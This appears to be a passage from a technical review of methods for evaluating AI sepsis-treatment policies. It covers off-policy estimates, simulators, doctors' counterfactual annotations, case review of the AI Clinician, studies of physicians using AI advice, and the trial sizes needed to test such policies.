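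Alif and colleagues count one policy as better than another only if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. They compared policies from 20 learning methods. Where at least one of the two policies used rarely given treatments, the method settled 6.6% of comparisons from the records alone. Assuming that the rare treatments were no better than the common ones raised this to 46.3%. But half of the added results would no longer hold if the rare treatments had as little as 9% of the largest hidden benefit that the records allow. On a sepsis simulator with known rules, none of the 152,237 comparisons that the method settled was wrong. When the researchers had to estimate the effects of common treatments from logs, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong.

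A simulator built from records also inherits any confounding in them. If it were built from the hospital log without severity, policy A would have a "true" mortality of 7.4% in the simulator, and an accurate estimator would reproduce that figure. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tests a new estimator on logs simulated from ICU-Sepsis and states that this is not a test of treatment effectiveness.

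Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, point out that ICU-Sepsis and similar simulators use fixed time steps. Their simulator can predict a patient's condition after any interval, which lets researchers test policies that decide when to act as well as what to do. It combines physiological equations with a neural network fitted to one patient's record. That record contains only one course of treatment, so predictions for other treatments must depend heavily on the equations.

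For a few real treatments, researchers can find out afterwards which treatment was right. Doctors adjust the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, until blood tests show that it is right for the patient. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (2024) compares off-policy estimates for warfarin dosing with a known true value. No such test shows the right dose of fluids or vasopressors for a patient with sepsis.

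### Doctors' estimates for treatments not given

Doctors may know something about treatments that the records don't include. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking doctors what would probably have happened to a patient under a different treatment, and call the answers annotations.

Adding the annotations to the log as extra patients gives the wrong result. Suppose doctors correctly estimate that half of the 200 severe patients in the altered log would have died on the low dose. Adding these estimates as 200 extra patients would give the log twice as many severe patients as the hospital admitted, and importance sampling would put policy A's mortality at 20.0% instead of 14.0%.

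Tang and Wiens instead divide each real patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the annotations, which keeps the mix of patients the same. If doctors annotate every alternative treatment and all treatments get equal weight, the estimate for a single decision is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) rᵢ + Σ_(a≠aᵢ) π(a | sᵢ) gᵢ(a) ]

where gᵢ(a) is the annotation for treatment a. The clinicians' probabilities no longer appear, so a rare treatment cannot produce a huge weight. On the altered log, this gives policy A the correct 14.0%. However, any error in the annotations carries through to the estimate. If the doctors believed that severe patients did equally well on either dose, it would be 12.0%, and if they believed that 70% would die on the low dose, it would be 18.0%.

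In a long stay, an annotation has to predict what would happen if the patient got a different treatment now and the target policy's treatments from then on. Doctors would find this very hard, so Tang and Wiens also tried annotations that assume usual care afterwards. They tested both kinds on the sepsis simulator, with 50 logs of 1,000 patients each and a simulated clinician who made the best choice at least 90% of the time.

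| Evidence used | Rank correlation | Correct on whether the policy beats the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Annotations as extra patients | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Weighted annotations, exact | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Weighted annotations, assuming usual care afterwards | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| The same, with a correction | 0.98 | 90.1% |

Importance sampling on the records alone rated about a third of the policies that were worse than the clinician as at least as good. Adding annotations that assumed usual care reduced this share to 22%, and correcting the annotations reduced it to 4%. The correction uses a model fitted to the records to estimate how much outcomes under usual care differ from those under the target policy.

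Large random errors in the annotations made little difference because they average out over many patients, but shared errors do not. The annotations all came from the simulator, not from doctors. If real doctors never give a treatment because they wrongly think it harmful, they will also annotate it as harmful. The estimate will then contain the same error, and the records cannot correct it because no patient received the treatment. The effective sample size does not help detect this error, since it was 994 out of 1,000 both with the exact annotations and with those that assumed usual care.

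With 25 treatments and ten decisions per stay, annotating every alternative for 500 patients would take 120,000 answers. Tang and Wiens suggest collecting some of the annotations and predicting the rest with a model. They advise using the method only on policies that have already passed every check on past records.

### Reading individual cases

Doctors can also read the notes of patients for whom a policy recommends something unusual. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions. They looked for patient groups in which the policy recommended much more treatment than clinicians gave, and for patients who died although the model predicted survival under the policy. They then compared simulated stays with the medical notes.

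One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians usually gave patients in her group about 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 mL and a moderate vasopressor dose. Her notes mention fluid in the lungs, which the extra fluid would probably have made worse. The recommendation was based on six patients, all of whom survived, while 148 of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment survived. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

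The other patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. In all five simulated stays under the policy, he was alive 90 days later. The model had no information about the tumour that caused his collapse, which fluids and vasopressors could not have treated.

Ji and colleagues then checked whether the problems were common. In the 100 patient groups where clinicians gave the policy's recommended treatment least often, that treatment had an average of 6.4 examples, compared with 154.5 for the most common treatment. These groups made up 26% of the training data. Clinicians most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of the groups, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

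In the model's simulations, patients also often left intensive care while still on vasopressors. Among survivors who were discharged, 52.8% of simulated stays ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of recorded stays. Ji and colleagues suggest this happened partly because a 4-hour step records a vasopressor even if staff stopped it early in the step. They suggest it also happened because the researchers, when preparing the data, ended every stay after 20 steps and moved the patient straight to the 90-day outcome, so the model learned that very ill patients can suddenly go home. The developers' check compared averages from simulated and recorded stays, which can agree even when the simulated stays have the wrong range of lengths.

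Case review finds errors that a single estimated value does not show, but it does not measure how much better or worse a policy is. Researchers choose extreme cases to review, and reviewers who know the outcome may judge a recommendation differently. Doctors may also reject a better treatment because it is unfamiliar. One advantage of annotations over case review is that annotators do not need to know what the policy recommends.

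### Doctors who see the advice

An off-policy estimate assumes that patients receive what the policy recommends. In practice a doctor would see the recommendation and then decide. If κ(a | s, b) is the probability that a doctor gives treatment a after seeing advice b, patients receive treatment according to the joint policy

π_joint(a | s) = Σ_b π(b | s) κ(a | s, b)

Past records cannot show κ, because the doctors who produced them were not given advice. On the hospital log, policy A would cause 16 more deaths per 1,000 patients if doctors always followed it. If they accepted its advice for a quarter of the severe patients who would otherwise get the high dose, it would cause four more. Policy B (high dose for severe patients only) would prevent four deaths per 1,000 if doctors always followed it, but two if they ignored its advice for half of the severe patients whose treatment it would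 change.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as they used the AI Clinician's recommendations on real past cases. Some ignored the advice throughout, some relied on at least part of it in every decision, and others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, following part of a recommendation and changing or delaying the rest. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the system but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it. A clinician who accepts the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor may give a combination that neither the policy nor the clinician alone would have chosen, so the policy's estimated value does not apply to that treatment.

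Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured the quality of treatment decisions made with AI advice. Their system finds the 100 past situations most similar to a patient's and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, it matched clinicians on 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions. Weighted importance sampling estimated its value at 2.97 above the clinicians' on the study's reward scale (interval 1.22 to 4.61). In patients with many abnormal findings, however, the estimate was 2.98 below the clinicians' value (interval from 6.24 below to 1.38 above).

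The researchers then randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice. Each physician treated four to six deliberately complex written cases, one of them without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment for each case from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the system's advice. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

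| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have done much worse than physicians without advice, but those who saw it did somewhat better than physicians without advice. This improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that the system helps. The only significant difference was between giving one recommended treatment and giving options to avoid (p = 0.002).

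Physicians often adapted a poor recommendation instead of accepting it. When the single recommendation was poor, they chose a treatment one step away from it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice, though this increase was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.09). These choices were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. Advice could also mislead physicians when the list of options to avoid included good treatments, as they then chose the listed treatments 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%.

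The system gave poor advice on hard cases despite its high match rate and clear estimated gain, so good results on those two measures don't guarantee good advice where decisions are difficult. However, the test used only six cases, and the researchers made it harder by choosing them partly because the model rated several treatments as plausible. The ratings are also expert opinions and don't measure patient outcomes. Physicians with similar training are likely to agree with the experts even where both are wrong.

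### Silent running and trials

A system can run silently on current patients, producing recommendations that staff do not see. This tests whether it works with data that arrive late or incomplete, and whether its match rate holds up outside a cleaned database. The test does not show how patients would fare under the policy, because they still receive the care their clinicians choose.

Zhao recommends moving from silent running to limited decision support and then to controlled studies, as the risk allows. Few treatment policies have got that far. In 2023, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested the AI Clinician prospectively in a clinical setting. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier evaluations of sepsis systems studied either the recommendations alone or whether clinicians accepted them, regardless of how good the recommendations were. Neither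 approach measures whether patients do better. The estimated benefits of the AI Clinician, OVISS and VentPilot all come from past records, not from trials.

A fairly small trial can test the most dramatic claims, but the more believable ones need very large trials. The AI Clinician's estimated value implied a mortality of about 8%, against 16.4% recorded. If that estimate is right, a trial would need about 235 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If doctors followed only some of the advice and achieved half the benefit, it would need about 1,100 per group. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 per group, and detecting policy B's small advantage on the hospital log would take more than 100,000.

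In some areas, researchers can randomise individual decisions. Studies of phone prompts for exercise do this many times for each person, so no unrecorded reason determines when a prompt is sent. Zhao notes that such rapid randomisation would be unethical for high-risk treatments, and that the phone studies usually measure a short-term response rather than long-term health.

### Other hospitals and departments

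A trial at one hospital would not show whether a policy works at another, because the benefit depends on what clinicians there already do. Policy B would prevent deaths at the logged hospital because clinicians there gave 20% of severe patients the low dose. It would prevent none at a hospital where every severe patient already got the high dose. At a hospital with the same prescribing habits but 500 severe patients in every 1,000, it would prevent ten deaths per 1,000 patients instead of four.

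Researchers usually test whether a policy transfers by repeating the off-policy estimate on another hospital's records, as the AI Clinician's developers did. The patients in those records developed their conditions under that hospital's own care. Zhao points out that a new policy changes patients' later conditions, so a model that is accurate on those records may become inaccurate once staff follow its advice. Zhao recommends testing policies on later years as well as other sites, and under different staffing and treatment protocols, because randomly splitting one database hides these differences.

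Sepsis data can also include surgical patients who don't have sepsis. The bypass patient whom Ji and colleagues examined met the study's criteria for sepsis, which included an antibiotic prescription, laboratory tests for infection and a raised organ-failure score, but her notes describe an ordinary recovery from surgery. Surgical patients often receive antibiotics as a precaution, which can help them meet such criteria, and a policy may then recommend treating them for sepsis.
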